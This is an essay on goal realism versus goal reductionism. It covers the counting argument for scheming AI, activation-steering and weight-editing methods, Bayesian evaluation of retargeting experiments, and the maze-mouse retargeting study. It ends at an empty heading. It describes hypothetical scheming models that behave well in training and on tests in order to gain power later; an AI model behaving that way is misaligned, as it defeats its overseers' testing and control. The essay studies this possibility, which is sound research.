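# What failed and successful retargeting experiments show about goal realism

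## What do goal realists and goal reductionists disagree about, and how could an edit to a network test it?

Goal realists and goal reductionists disagree about what it means for an AI system to have a goal. Goal realists hold that a goal is a real cause inside the system and is fundamental to explaining what the system does. Goal reductionists hold that talk of goals only sorts behaviour into patterns, and that the behaviour comes from many learned habits, each triggered by some feature of the situation. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by editing the inside of a neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI. If a network stores its goal in one place, changing what is stored there should make the network pursue something else.

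Suppose a delivery robot always finds its way back to its charging dock. A goal realist would say that something inside the robot represents being at the dock as the outcome to bring about, and that its turns and stops follow from this. A reductionist would say that the robot has learned rules such as "follow the left-hand wall" and "turn towards green lights", which happen to lead to the dock in the buildings where it trained. Both accounts fit the robot's ordinary behaviour, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when an engineer edits its network to try to make it head for the loading bay instead.

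### The counting argument for scheming

The terms "goal realist" and "goal reductionist" come from a dispute about scheming. A scheming AI behaves well in training because it has worked out that good behaviour will help it gain power later. Its developers would learn little from testing it, since it has the same reason to behave well on the tests.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a counting argument for expecting training to produce schemers. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well: the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer can want almost anything in the long run (paperclips, staples, happiness), because each of these goals gives it the same reason to collect coins for now. So most of the models that score well are schemers, and other things equal,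 we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith doubts this strict version, since training might favour a class of models even if it has few members. He is more persuaded by a "hazy" version, on which the possibility deserves real weight because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer. He puts the chance at about 25% for goal-directed models that understand their own training and that developers train by ordinary methods.

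Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. They begin their reply to the counting argument with a parody, in which a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Among all the functions that get those 992 sums right, the share that also gets even half of the other sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on everything else, but real networks learn to add.

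Why would counting work for goals if it fails for functions? The most plausible defence that Belrose and Pope can find comes from the philosopher Michael Huemer. The principle of indifference tells us to give equal probability to outcomes when we have no reason to favour any of them, and it yields contradictions if we apply it to everything at once. Huemer's remedy is to apply it only to explanatorily fundamental variables. If X explains Y, we may spread our probability evenly over X, and we then have to derive the probabilities for Y from that. What a network does on unseen sums is a Y. For a count of goals to fare any better, goals must be an X, which means that they must come before behaviour in the order of explanation. This is the tacit premise that Belrose and Pope attack under the name of goal realism. (They reject Huemer's principle as well, so the attack on goal realism is a second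 line of argument for readers who still like some form of indifference.)

The counting argument may not need the premise in quite this form. Commenters on the essay, including Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, defended corrected versions of the count, one of which weights possible goals by their simplicity. Its defenders say this correctly predicts that networks generalise, while still leaving most of the weight on goals we wouldn't want. That version relies less on Huemer, though it still treats the goal as a thing that training selects.

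### The goal slot and the goal-achieving engine

Belrose and Pope define goal reductionism as the view that "goal-talk is just a way of categorizing certain patterns of behavior". On this view, an AI learns a collection of heuristics, which people may or may not find useful to summarize as a goal. The AI might even come to describe itself as having a goal, but only after it has learned the behaviour.

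Carlsmith noticed that some analyses of scheming treat a model as if it had a "goal slot" cleanly separable from a "goal-achieving engine", which is a simple way to picture the realist view. The slot holds the system's goal, and the engine is everything else: a model of the world, the ability to reason from ends to means, and other skills. If the goal in the slot changes, the unaltered engine immediately starts working towards the new one. In the robot, the slot would hold "dock", and the engine would include the map, the route planner and the control of the wheels.

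Carlsmith called it a very open question whether AIs would have this structure and said he was sceptical that humans do. He calls goal-directedness clean when cognition is structured this way. Messy goal-directedness emerges from a tangle of locally triggered heuristics, impulses and desires, which makes it hard to separate goals from beliefs or skills. He treats the difference as a spectrum and suspects that humans fall somewhere in the middle. People often manage a decent first attempt at a task they have never done before, which suggests a reusable engine. But they also do things like take a cookie as they pass the jar, without having decided to.

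Messiness ties competence to values. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal-welfare causes, while Fred enjoys doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do it better, because Bob's compassion will interfere with his work. Practice can also change values. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who spends a million years stacking bricks while a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at it, and doubts that he would emerge as the same altruist with a new skill. If networks are like this, an experimenter who swaps a network's goal should expect the network to lose some skill.

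Belrose and Pope predict that networks will lie towards the messy end, because goal slots are inefficient. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a system with full separation has to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case it is useful for another, and can't use shortcuts that work only for its present goal. Carlsmith partly agrees. He thinks pressure to perform quickly in a narrow range of situations favours local heuristics, while pressure to adapt across many situations favours explicit reasoning about goals. I take this to mean that the answer could differ between networks.

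 Messiness would not make a system safe, either: Carlsmith points out that humans are messy and seek power all the same.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The slot-and-engine picture combines three claims: that goals explain behaviour, that the network has a separable goal slot, and that the slot accepts any goal. The first could be true without the second, and the second without the third.

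A goal could explain what a network does without being located in any one part of it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of cheese-seeking systems, which may look alike from outside but work in radically different ways. Even one system may contain several algorithms that all lead to cheese. The paper adds that a goal need not be wholly encoded in the agent, because the environment partly defines it. A network could also have a separable slot for a goal that doesn't explain much of its behavior. Belrose and Pope argue that even an explicit inner objective might bear little relation to what the whole system pursues.

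A slot might also accept only some kinds of goal. The robot's slot could hold any location on its map but be unable to hold "keep the corridors quiet". In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth, whose proposal for editing goals comes up below, calls a search process retargetable if it can take any goal "from a fairly wide class", which need not include every goal. A route-finding program, for example, accepts any start and end point on its map. The counting argument needs a wide class because it relies on the large number of goals a schemer might have, such as making paperclips or staples. A slot that holds only locations would give the argument little support.

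Retargeting means editing a network's internals, without ordinary retraining, so that it competently pursues a different goal. Such an experiment gives direct evidence about whether the network has a separable goal slot, but it shows whether the slot can hold a particular goal only if the experimenter tried that goal. It gives only indirect evidence about whether goals explain behaviour. If an experimenter can set a part of the network that then steers everything the network does, that part is a very good candidate for a goal in the realist's sense. But if the edit fails, a realist can still say that the goal is real and spread through the whole network.

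Reductionists such as Belrose and Pope hold that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in at least some possible situation. But reductionists have reason to doubt that a small, local edit could change the behaviour in such an orderly way.

### "Just retarget the search"

The test grew out of a safety proposal. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, asked what we could do with really good interpretability tools, that is, tools for working out what happens inside a network. His answer was to "just retarget the search", and it rests on two assumptions. One is that the AI ends up with an internal concept of something we would like it to aim at, such as human values or what the user intends. The other is that it develops a general-purpose search process, which looks for ways to reach whatever goal it receives. The procedure is then short:

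- Find the AI's internal concept of the desired target.
- Find the search process.
- Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

Wentworth acknowledged that either assumption might fail. That possibility makes the proposal useful as a test, because its last step can work only if the search takes its goal as something like a separate input.

The main objection appears in the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, where Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought retargetable search unlikely because search takes so much more computation than heuristics. A model that can do 10^15 calculations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work is in coming up with those plans, and changing the final criterion doesn't change that work. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess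 program that searches through moves using specialised rules for judging who is winning. Those rules would no longer help if Stockfish were told to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has.

Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance (ignoring the walls) is a helpful guide whatever the destination. He also argued that search works by breaking a problem into subproblems, so a search process has to accept new targets all the time. The main disagreement is over how much of a network's skill is specific to its current goal. If Shah is right, an experimenter could find the slot, rewrite it correctly and still get a network that pursues the new goal badly.

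### What there is to edit

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and produces a new list. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, and they vary with the input. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that govern the arithmetic, and after training they stay the same for every input.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One Llama model, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). For each token the model keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which successive layers refine until the last one produces a prediction of the next token. Researchers make many of their edits in the residual stream. Because a list of numbers defines a point in a space of many dimensions, they speak of "directions"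 in the model's activations. A direction might correspond to a topic, a tone or, as goal realists hope, a goal.

Additive steering is the simplest edit. The experimenter adds a fixed vector to the activations while the network runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here h is the original activation, v is the vector, and α sets how strongly v is added. *Steering Awareness* (2025) computes a concept's vector by taking a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" plus the concept and subtracting its average activations on 152 neutral words. Adding a vector for "ocean" while a model answers a question about lunch, for example, may shift the answer towards the sea. The same v is added whatever the network is doing, but *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that its effect still depends on the network's state when it is added.

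Activation patching replaces activations instead of adding to them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Copying the right activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run makes the model answer "Paris". To retarget a network this way, the experimenter needs a run in which the network already pursues the other goal, and no such run exists if the network has only ever had one goal.

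A subspace swap is a patch that moves only some of the directions in an activation and leaves the others alone:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The matrix P specifies which directions to exchange. In an example from *pyvene* (2024), a software library for such experiments, the model reads "The capital of Spain is", and the code replaces just three dimensions of one activation with their values from "The capital of Italy is". Choosing the directions is the hard part, because a concept may not line up with individual entries of the activation. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses a method that learns a rotation of the whole space, swaps some of the rotated dimensions and then rotates back. In effect, it searches for a basis (a set of directions for describing the activations) in which the swap works.

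A weight graft changes the network itself. The experimenter starts from an original network and a fine-tuned copy, meaning one with some further training, and moves a small set of weights from the copy into the original. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) writes this as

$$\theta' = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

where θ_ft and θ_pre are the fine-tuned and original weights, and γ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights to take from the copy. To use a question from Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, suppose the copy has learned who the new pope is: a graft can show which of its weights the original needs in order to answer correctly. They prefer grafts to patches for locating knowledge, because a patch wipes out whatever information had already reached that point in the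 network, and a graft leaves it in place. To retarget the robot this way, you would train a copy to seek the loading bay and see how few of its weights would redirect the original.

Editing a network's activations can be equivalent to editing its weights. *Why Steering Works* (2026) shows that adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is equivalent to changing the layer's bias, which is the part of its weights that it adds to its result as a constant.

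### What counts as success and as failure

A retargeting succeeds if the network competently pursues the new goal over many steps. One changed move isn't enough, because directly changing the output could make the robot turn left once without making the loading bay its goal. The robot should reach the bay from different starting points and find another route when something blocks its way.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) illustrates this standard with an edit to a state rather than a goal. The model tracks a state through a series of moves, and the researchers overwrite its record of that state. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the false state in 80% and 91% of cases. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the upcoming move, the result changed to match, so the edit had not simply inserted an answer. In the version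 with the higher score, the model also followed the altered course about 86% of the time at each of the next three states. An edit to a goal should pass the same kind of check, which means the rest of the network should keep working and use the new goal.

A retargeting edit can fail in two ways, one of which is that it doesn't change the agent's behavior as intended. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigating a grid. The researchers used probes, which are small classifiers that read information from activations, and found internal states that fit the view of the agent as goal-directed. Yet simple activation patching did not reliably alter what the agent did. The researchers left open whether those states cause the behavior. That seems right, because the network may never use the information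 a probe finds, and patching can miss information the network does use.

In the other form, the edit only damages behaviour. The robot stops reaching the dock and doesn't reach the loading bay either. This is weak evidence of a goal slot, because almost any large enough disturbance will stop a network from doing what it did before. If the robot now circles in the corridor, its behaviour alone won't show whether it has lost its goal, its map or its ability to steer.

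## Why might one success count for more than one failure?

Suppose one laboratory edits the delivery robot's network and the robot starts navigating competently to the loading bay, while ten other laboratories edit the same network and fail to redirect the robot. Most people would conclude that the network has a goal slot and that ten laboratories missed it, rather than average the results. Whether they would be right depends on how often such experiments miss a slot, how often they falsely indicate one, and whether the ten failures had the same cause.

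### What a single example can settle

"This network has a goal slot" is an existential claim. It means that some part of the network holds the goal in some code (a pattern of numbers that stands for one goal or another), and that some method of editing could rewrite it. One genuine example is enough to make the claim true. A failed edit shows only that one method, aimed at one part and written in one code, didn't work. There is always another combination to try, so no finite number of failures can prove that the network has no goal slot.

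The philosopher Karl Popper built much of his account of science on this difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates it with unicorns and swans: failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere, but one black swan refutes "all swans are white". Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could show it to be false, and a bare existential claim doesn't meet that standard. If a goal realist says only that there is a slot somewhere, failed edits can't refute the claim, so its survival doesn't count in its favor.

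Popper did think that an existential claim could become testable as part of a larger theory. Chemists looked in vain for element 72, now called hafnium, until Niels Bohr derived several of its properties from his theory of the atom, which helped them find it. A realist could similarly predict which layer of the robot's network holds the slot and how the network encodes locations there. An edit that failed in that layer would then count against the prediction, although the bare claim that the slot exists would still stand.

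Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, allows that a fruitless search can refute an existential claim if it covers the whole search space. A network is much smaller than the world, but searching all of it is realistic only for toy networks, or for a narrow version of the claim, such as "the slot is a single neuron". A single layer with 4,096 activations has about 10^1233 possible subsets of activations, and the slot might lie along directions that don't line up with any of them.

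What a success shows also depends on which networks the claim covers. A success in the robot shows that at least one network has a slot, but a language model with different training might have none. The claim that every capable agent has a goal slot somewhere is harder to test than either kind of claim above, because one success covers only one agent and a failed edit may have missed that agent's slot. The dispute over scheming is about future AI systems in general, so a success in one small network does less to settle it than to settle whether that network has a slot.

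Interpretability researchers have written similar rules for interpreting their own results. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) searched the language model Alpaca for the variables of a proposed algorithm. Its method learns which directions to swap between runs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the predictions held every time, the researchers would conclude that they had found a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only correct description. Failing to find one would not prove that none existed, partly because they can test only the algorithms they think of.

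*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which deals with claims about how models explain themselves, has a stricter rule. A negative result supports only the verdict "not established", because it comes from one intervention at one site and one strength, read on one measure. A positive result supports a causal claim only if it passes a control for specificity and the researchers show that they compared like with like and changed the variable they claim to have changed.

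That second requirement limits the argument from logic. A genuine slot would settle the question, but an experimenter has only a report that an edit worked, and the report may be wrong.

### How far each result should move the odds

If a test can err in both directions, a success is no longer proof, but a failure still has some value as evidence. The philosopher Elliott Sober made the second point in 2009 about the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". He used the law of likelihood, under which a result favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. If a success is more probable with a slot than without one, a failure must be more probable without one, so a failure is always at least slight evidence of absence. Strevens uses the name "risk principle" for the rule that if one outcome of an experiment would support a hypothesis, the other has to count against it. "Not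 established" is therefore a sensible verdict on most failed edits, though they still provide some evidence against a slot.

Two numbers determine how much a result is worth. The sensitivity, s, is the probability that the test finds a goal slot when there is one. The false-positive rate, f, is the probability that it reports a slot when there is none. A likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is in the two cases:

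$$\text{success: } \frac{s}{f} \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } \frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

Multiplying the odds you gave the slot beforehand by the ratio gives your new odds. Someone who starts at even odds (50%) and sees a success with a ratio of 6 moves to odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. The same success moves a sceptic who starts at 5% only to 24%.

A success counts for more than a failure if it moves the odds by a larger factor. Since a failure divides the odds by (1−f)/(1−s), the condition is

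$$\frac{s}{f} > \frac{1-f}{1-s}$$

Multiplying out gives s(1−s) > f(1−f), and moving everything to one side gives

$$(s-f)(1-s-f) > 0$$

In any useful test s is larger than f, so the first bracket is positive and the condition holds exactly when s + f is less than 1. This is the same as s < 1−f, where 1−f is the specificity, the probability that the test correctly reports no slot when there is none. A success therefore counts for more than a failure when the test is worse at detecting a slot that exists than at correctly reporting that there is none.

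Someone who starts at even odds gives a success a probability of (s + f)/2, so the condition means they should expect the edit to fail. A success moves the odds further than a failure would because it is the less expected result.

The numbers in this table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real retargeting method. The last two columns start from a 50% prior probability that a slot exists.

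| Sensitivity s | False-positive rate f | Ratio for a success | Ratio for a failure | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.74 | 86% | 42% |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 55% | 48% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 1/19 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.2 | 1/14 | 76% | 7% |

With s = 0.3 and f = 0.05, the usual intuition is correct. The test misses most slots but seldom succeeds when there is no slot, so it takes about six independent failures to cancel one success. If f rises to 0.25, a success still counts for more than a failure, but neither is strong evidence. Someone who saw the robot reach the loading bay would learn almost nothing about whether it has a slot, because a robot without one would get there nearly as often.

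With s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the asymmetry disappears, and one failure exactly cancels one success. If s stays at 0.95 but the false positive rate f rises to 0.30, the asymmetry reverses. This might be the case for an edit that can push almost any network into almost any behaviour. A success with such an edit would be weaker evidence than one of its rare failures.

So the logical argument from existential claims describes a limiting case, in which f is zero and any success is conclusive. Real experiments may come close to it, but researchers have to show that for each method. For example, the patching experiment on the grid-navigating language model did not reliably change what the agent did. To know how strongly this failure counts against a goal slot, we would need to estimate how often the same patching would redirect an agent that had one.

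### People disagree about the chance of missing a slot

Strevens defends the slogan about absence of evidence differently. His example is an expedition searching for fossils of a creature intermediate between two living species. If it finds one, everyone agrees that the creature existed, because a creature that never existed can't leave a fossil. Everyone also agrees that finding none would count somewhat against the creature's existence, but scientists disagree about how much, because they have different opinions about where it lived, how readily its remains fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Strevens suggests that the slogan means that absence of evidence isn't *objective* evidence of absence. He presents this as an interpretation of what statisticians mean. One consequence, which he calls rather extreme, is that no amount of fruitless searching, short of a complete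 search, would count as scientific evidence against an existential claim.

The same problem arises with goal slots, because the sensitivity of an edit is an average over the codes the slot might use:

$$s = \sum_i P(\text{success} \mid \text{slot in code } i)\; P(\text{code } i)$$

An experimenter might hope to measure the first factor in each term, but the second is a matter of opinion until someone knows how networks store goals. Suppose that an edit works 75% of the time if it suits the slot's code and never works otherwise. A researcher who gives an 80% chance that it suits the code gets s = 0.6, while a colleague who gives a 10% chance gets s = 0.075. With f = 0.05, a failure has a ratio of 0.42 for the first researcher, who learns something substantial from it, and 0.97 for the colleague, who learns almost nothing.

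But the comparison with fossils fails for successes, because a success may be a false positive. An edit may redirect a network that has no goal slot, by a route the network doesn't normally use. If f were zero, both researchers would treat a success as proof, whatever they thought about codes. With f = 0.05, they disagree about successes too, because the ratio is 12 for one and 1.5 for the other. To agree about successes, they would need to measure f and show that it is very small.

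Strevens has another argument that does carry over, at least in part. Finding the fossil is evidence for the creature, and the creature is in turn evidence that the two species share an ancestor. When he works out how strongly the fossil supports common ancestry, the chance of finding it cancels out, because that chance is about the same on either theory once the creature has existed. Retargeting has the same two steps, since a success is evidence for a slot and a slot is evidence for goal realism. Let a be the probability of a slot if realism is true, and b its probability if reductionism is true. Without false positives, the ratios for realism against reductionism are

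$$\text{success: } \frac{as}{bs} = \frac{a}{b} \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } \frac{1-as}{1-bs}$$

The sensitivity, s, cancels out of the ratio for a success but not for a failure. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.1 (again illustrative), a success has a ratio of 6 however poor the method is, while a failure has a ratio of 0.85 if s is 0.3 and 0.48 if s is 0.95. People who disagree about the method could therefore still agree about what a success means for realism, provided they agree on a and b and on a slot being equally easy to find whichever view is right. That last assumption is less secure for slots than for fossils, because a reductionist may expect any slot to be partial and tangled up with other machinery, and so harder to rewrite.

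### Ten failures may be little better than one

Repeating a weak test can make up for its weakness if the attempts are independent. With s = 0.3 and f = 0.05, one failure has a ratio of 0.74, and ten independent failures have a ratio of 0.74^10, or about 0.05. That would lower someone's confidence that there is a slot from 50% to under 5%. Attempts are independent in this sense if, given that there is a slot, one failure doesn't change the probability that the next attempt will fail, and the same holds given that there is no slot. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that even a very lopsided test gives accurate diagnoses after enough repetitions, as long as they stay independent in this way.

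Repeated edits may well not be independent. Suppose that a method has a 0.6 chance of being blind to the slot's code, meaning that it can never rewrite a goal written that way, and that it otherwise succeeds in 75% of attempts. Its sensitivity on a single attempt is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, as before. Suppose also that the method fixes the false positives: in a network without a slot, there is a 5% chance that the method has a flaw that makes it succeed every time, and otherwise it never succeeds. (These numbers are illustrative too.) After n failures and no successes, the ratio is

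$$\frac{0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.25^{\,n}}{0.95}$$

This gives 0.74 after one failure, 0.66 after two and 0.64 after three. The figure never falls below about 0.63, however many times the experimenter repeats the edit. Someone who started at 50% would end at 39% instead of under 5%. The first few repeats rule out bad luck but leave the possibility that the method can't work on this slot at all.

The sensitivity of each new attempt also falls as failures accumulate. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the general pattern: when two tests tend to agree more than chance would predict, the second is less sensitive among the cases that the first one missed. In the example above, the chance of finding an existing slot is 0.30 on the first attempt, 0.11 after one failure and 0.03 after two.

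Researchers have estimated how much of this happens in bowel cancer screening, which tests stool for traces of blood. Some adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) don't bleed for years. In *Nonbleeding adenomas*, van der Meulen, Lansdorp-Vogelaar and colleagues (2016) simulated a Dutch trial that invited people to repeated rounds of the test. They first assumed that every miss was due to chance. The simulation matched the first round but predicted too many detections in the second. It predicted that smaller, less advanced adenomas would be detected in 1.7% of participants, but the trial found them in 1.2%, according to a longer account of the study in *Improving the Performance*.

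The researchers could reproduce the second round only by assuming that the test systematically missed 73% of non-advanced adenomas and 26% of advanced ones. This makes sense because the first round removes many of the growths that bleed and leaves the ones that don't. The percentages depend on the model, but the model with systematic misses also did better on a third round that the researchers had not used to fit it. Rerunning a failed edit is similar. If the edit could have worked, it probably would have done so in the first few attempts.

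Successes can be correlated as well. The screening researchers had to assume that 30% of false positives were systematic, as they would be in people with another lasting cause of bleeding. If a flaw in an editing method makes it redirect networks that have no slot, it may do so every time. Under the assumptions above, a second success with the same method leaves the ratio at 6 rather than raising it to 36, because a flawed method would succeed again too. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* warns that repeating a medical test under the same conditions may not give an independent observation, and recommends following a positive result with a different kind of test.

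For a failed edit, the equivalent is to try a method that would be blind to different codes. Suppose a second method has the same 0.6 chance of being blind, independently of the first. Enough failures with both methods bring the ratio down to about 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.40. No number of failures with one method could bring it that low. Researchers could measure how independent the two methods are by planting slots in networks, running both methods on them, and counting how often both miss the same slot.

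Suppose each of the eleven laboratories used a method with s = 0.3 and f = 0.05. If all eleven methods were independent, the success multiplies the odds by 6 and the ten failures multiply them by 0.05, for a combined ratio of about 0.28. Someone who started at 50% should end at 22% and conclude that the success was probably a false positive. If the ten laboratories that failed all used one method and the successful laboratory used another, the ten failures multiply the odds by only about 0.63. The combined ratio is then 3.8, and the same person should end at 79%.

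## What does a successful retargeting show about goals?

In 2023, researchers changed one number inside a trained network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes, and the mouse often went to a place they had chosen instead of to the cheese. This looks a lot like the delivery robot heading for the loading bay, but it is still unclear whether the researchers changed the mouse's goal or only its belief about where the cheese was.

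### One number in a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained for earlier work on goal misgeneralisation. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The network has 3.5 million weights. Its input is a small image of the whole maze, and at each step it moves a mouse one square or leaves it in place. In training, it received a reward of 10 when the mouse reached the cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" were therefore almost equally good policies during training.

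When the cheese was not in the corner, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split at a fork, Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Their predictions were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. An efficient cheese-seeker would ignore this distance because it can't walk through walls, but this mouse was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line. A reductionist can already cite this as a sign that nearby cheese triggers a habit. Mini and colleagues describe the network as having several goals, with the context determining which one it pursues.

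About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that works like a coarse map of the maze. The researchers moved the cheese around and found 11 channels whose high values followed it.

They then used activation patching to check whether the network relies on these channels. They overwrote all 11 with values from another maze and recorded whether the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed. Across 200 mazes, the move changed 40% of the time when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and 11% of the time when it had the cheese in the same place. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the second figure should have been close to zero, so they probably carry a little other information too.

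A broader version of the check gave a weaker result. Across every open square of 30 mazes, patching the 11 channels shifted the mouse's action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the other maze's cheese could be anywhere and 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 other randomly chosen channels, the shifts were 0.54% and 0.60%. So the cheese's location made a clear difference only in the channels that seemed to track it, but those channels also had a larger effect than the others when the location stayed the same. Mini and colleagues suspect they had picked channels with unusually large effects on behaviour. They also point out that the same average could come from many tiny changes or from a few large ones at important squares.

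For the retargeting itself, they set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the point on the grid that matched their chosen target, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often went to the target and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and computed

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

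Here t is the number of moves on the shortest path to the target, and π(a_i | s_i) is the probability that the mouse makes the correct move at step i. The result is a kind of average of these probabilities. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave 0.647 and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695.

These figures are average probabilities per move, so the chance of completing a whole path is much lower. At 0.647 per move, a mouse would complete a ten-move path without an error only about 1% of the time. The average also combines easy targets with hard ones. The edit raised the probability of reaching squares at every distance from the mouse's usual route to the top-right corner, but squares far from that route remained much harder to reach.

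Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits they had not found, and they call its goal representations "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". Redundant and distributed representations fit poorly with a single slot that holds the goal. A realist could still say that the network keeps several copies of the same setting, and that editing one copy can have some effect.

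### Two vectors that worked in only one direction

The same researchers also tried additive steering. They recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present, did the same with the cheese removed, and took the difference. Across 100 mazes, subtracting this "cheese vector" made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork, but adding it had no effect on that choice.

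They made a "top-right vector" from two versions of a maze, one with an open path further up into the corner. This vector showed the reverse pattern: adding it made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to. Changing the strength of either vector made no noticeable difference.

Turner, who supervised the project, calls these "motivational vectors". He found that they can be combined, so that adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector makes the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. However, if the cheese vector controlled how much the mouse wants cheese, increasing it should have made at least some undecided mice more likely to go for it.

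The cheese vector makes more sense as information about the maze than as a general desire for cheese. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting it often made the mouse behave as it would if they had hidden the cheese. The match is only approximate, since subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese led to the same behaviour in two of their example mazes but not in a third. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, and a general desire for cheese shouldn't depend on where the cheese is.

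This reading could explain the failures of both vectors. In a maze with visible cheese, the network already has the information "there is cheese here," so adding it would change nothing, while subtracting it would remove something the network was using. In a maze whose far corner is closed off, adding "the corner is open" would give the network new information, but subtracting it would do nothing because that information wasn't there. Mini and colleagues instead prefer the explanation that the network tracks how high a priority the corner is, and that the top-right vector raises this priority. That would be closer to a change of goal, but it doesn't by itself explain why subtracting the vector failed to lower the priority.

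### Did the edit change a goal or a belief?

You could send the delivery robot to the loading bay by convincing it that its dock was there. It would go to the bay, and it would still be looking for its dock. Let g stand for the kind of thing an agent seeks, and let L be its record of where things are. The agent heads for

$$\text{destination} = L(g)$$

An experimenter can change the agent's destination by rewriting g, which changes its goal, or L(g), which changes a belief. The agent's arrival at a new place doesn't show which one the experimenter rewrote.

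The edit to channel 55 looks like a change to L. In ordinary mazes the channel's values are high where the cheese is, so a high value somewhere else most naturally means that the cheese is there. The edited mouse also kept its old habits, as a mouse with its old goals and a false belief would. It sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. When the researchers patched in a cheese location far from the top-right corner, the mouse usually went towards the corner anyway.

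The false-positive rate could be high, because almost any network that finds its way to a visible object needs some record of where the object is, whether or not it has a goal slot. If, for illustration, editing that record redirected 90% of networks with a slot and 80% of networks without one, a success would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Someone who was 50% confident that a network had a goal slot would then become 53% confident.

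One reply is that the distinction between beliefs and goals makes little sense in such a simple network. Any motivation has to consist of circuits that pull the mouse towards one place or another, and channel 55 feeds such a circuit. If the network uses the cheese's location only to approach it, "the cheese is here" and "go here" may be two descriptions of the same number. This seems partly right, but it doesn't help the realist much, because the slot-and-engine picture needs a goal that can change while the agent's beliefs stay the same. If nothing in the network distinguishes its goal from its beliefs, the network doesn't have that structure.

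To tell a changed goal from a changed belief, an experimenter needs an environment with more than one thing to seek. Suppose a maze contains cheese and a key, and an edit sends a cheese-seeking mouse to the key. The experimenter should leave the edit in place and move both objects. The mouse should go to the key's new position if the edit changed its goal, and to the key's old position if the edit made it believe the cheese was there. A probe could also check whether the network still represents the cheese's true location, which a change of goal should not affect.

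Another check would be to train a copy of the network to avoid cheese. If the copy still used channel 55 as a record of where the cheese is, writing a false location into that channel should drive the mouse away from that location. If the edit instead acted as an instruction to go there, the mouse should still approach.

### An agent that switched keys

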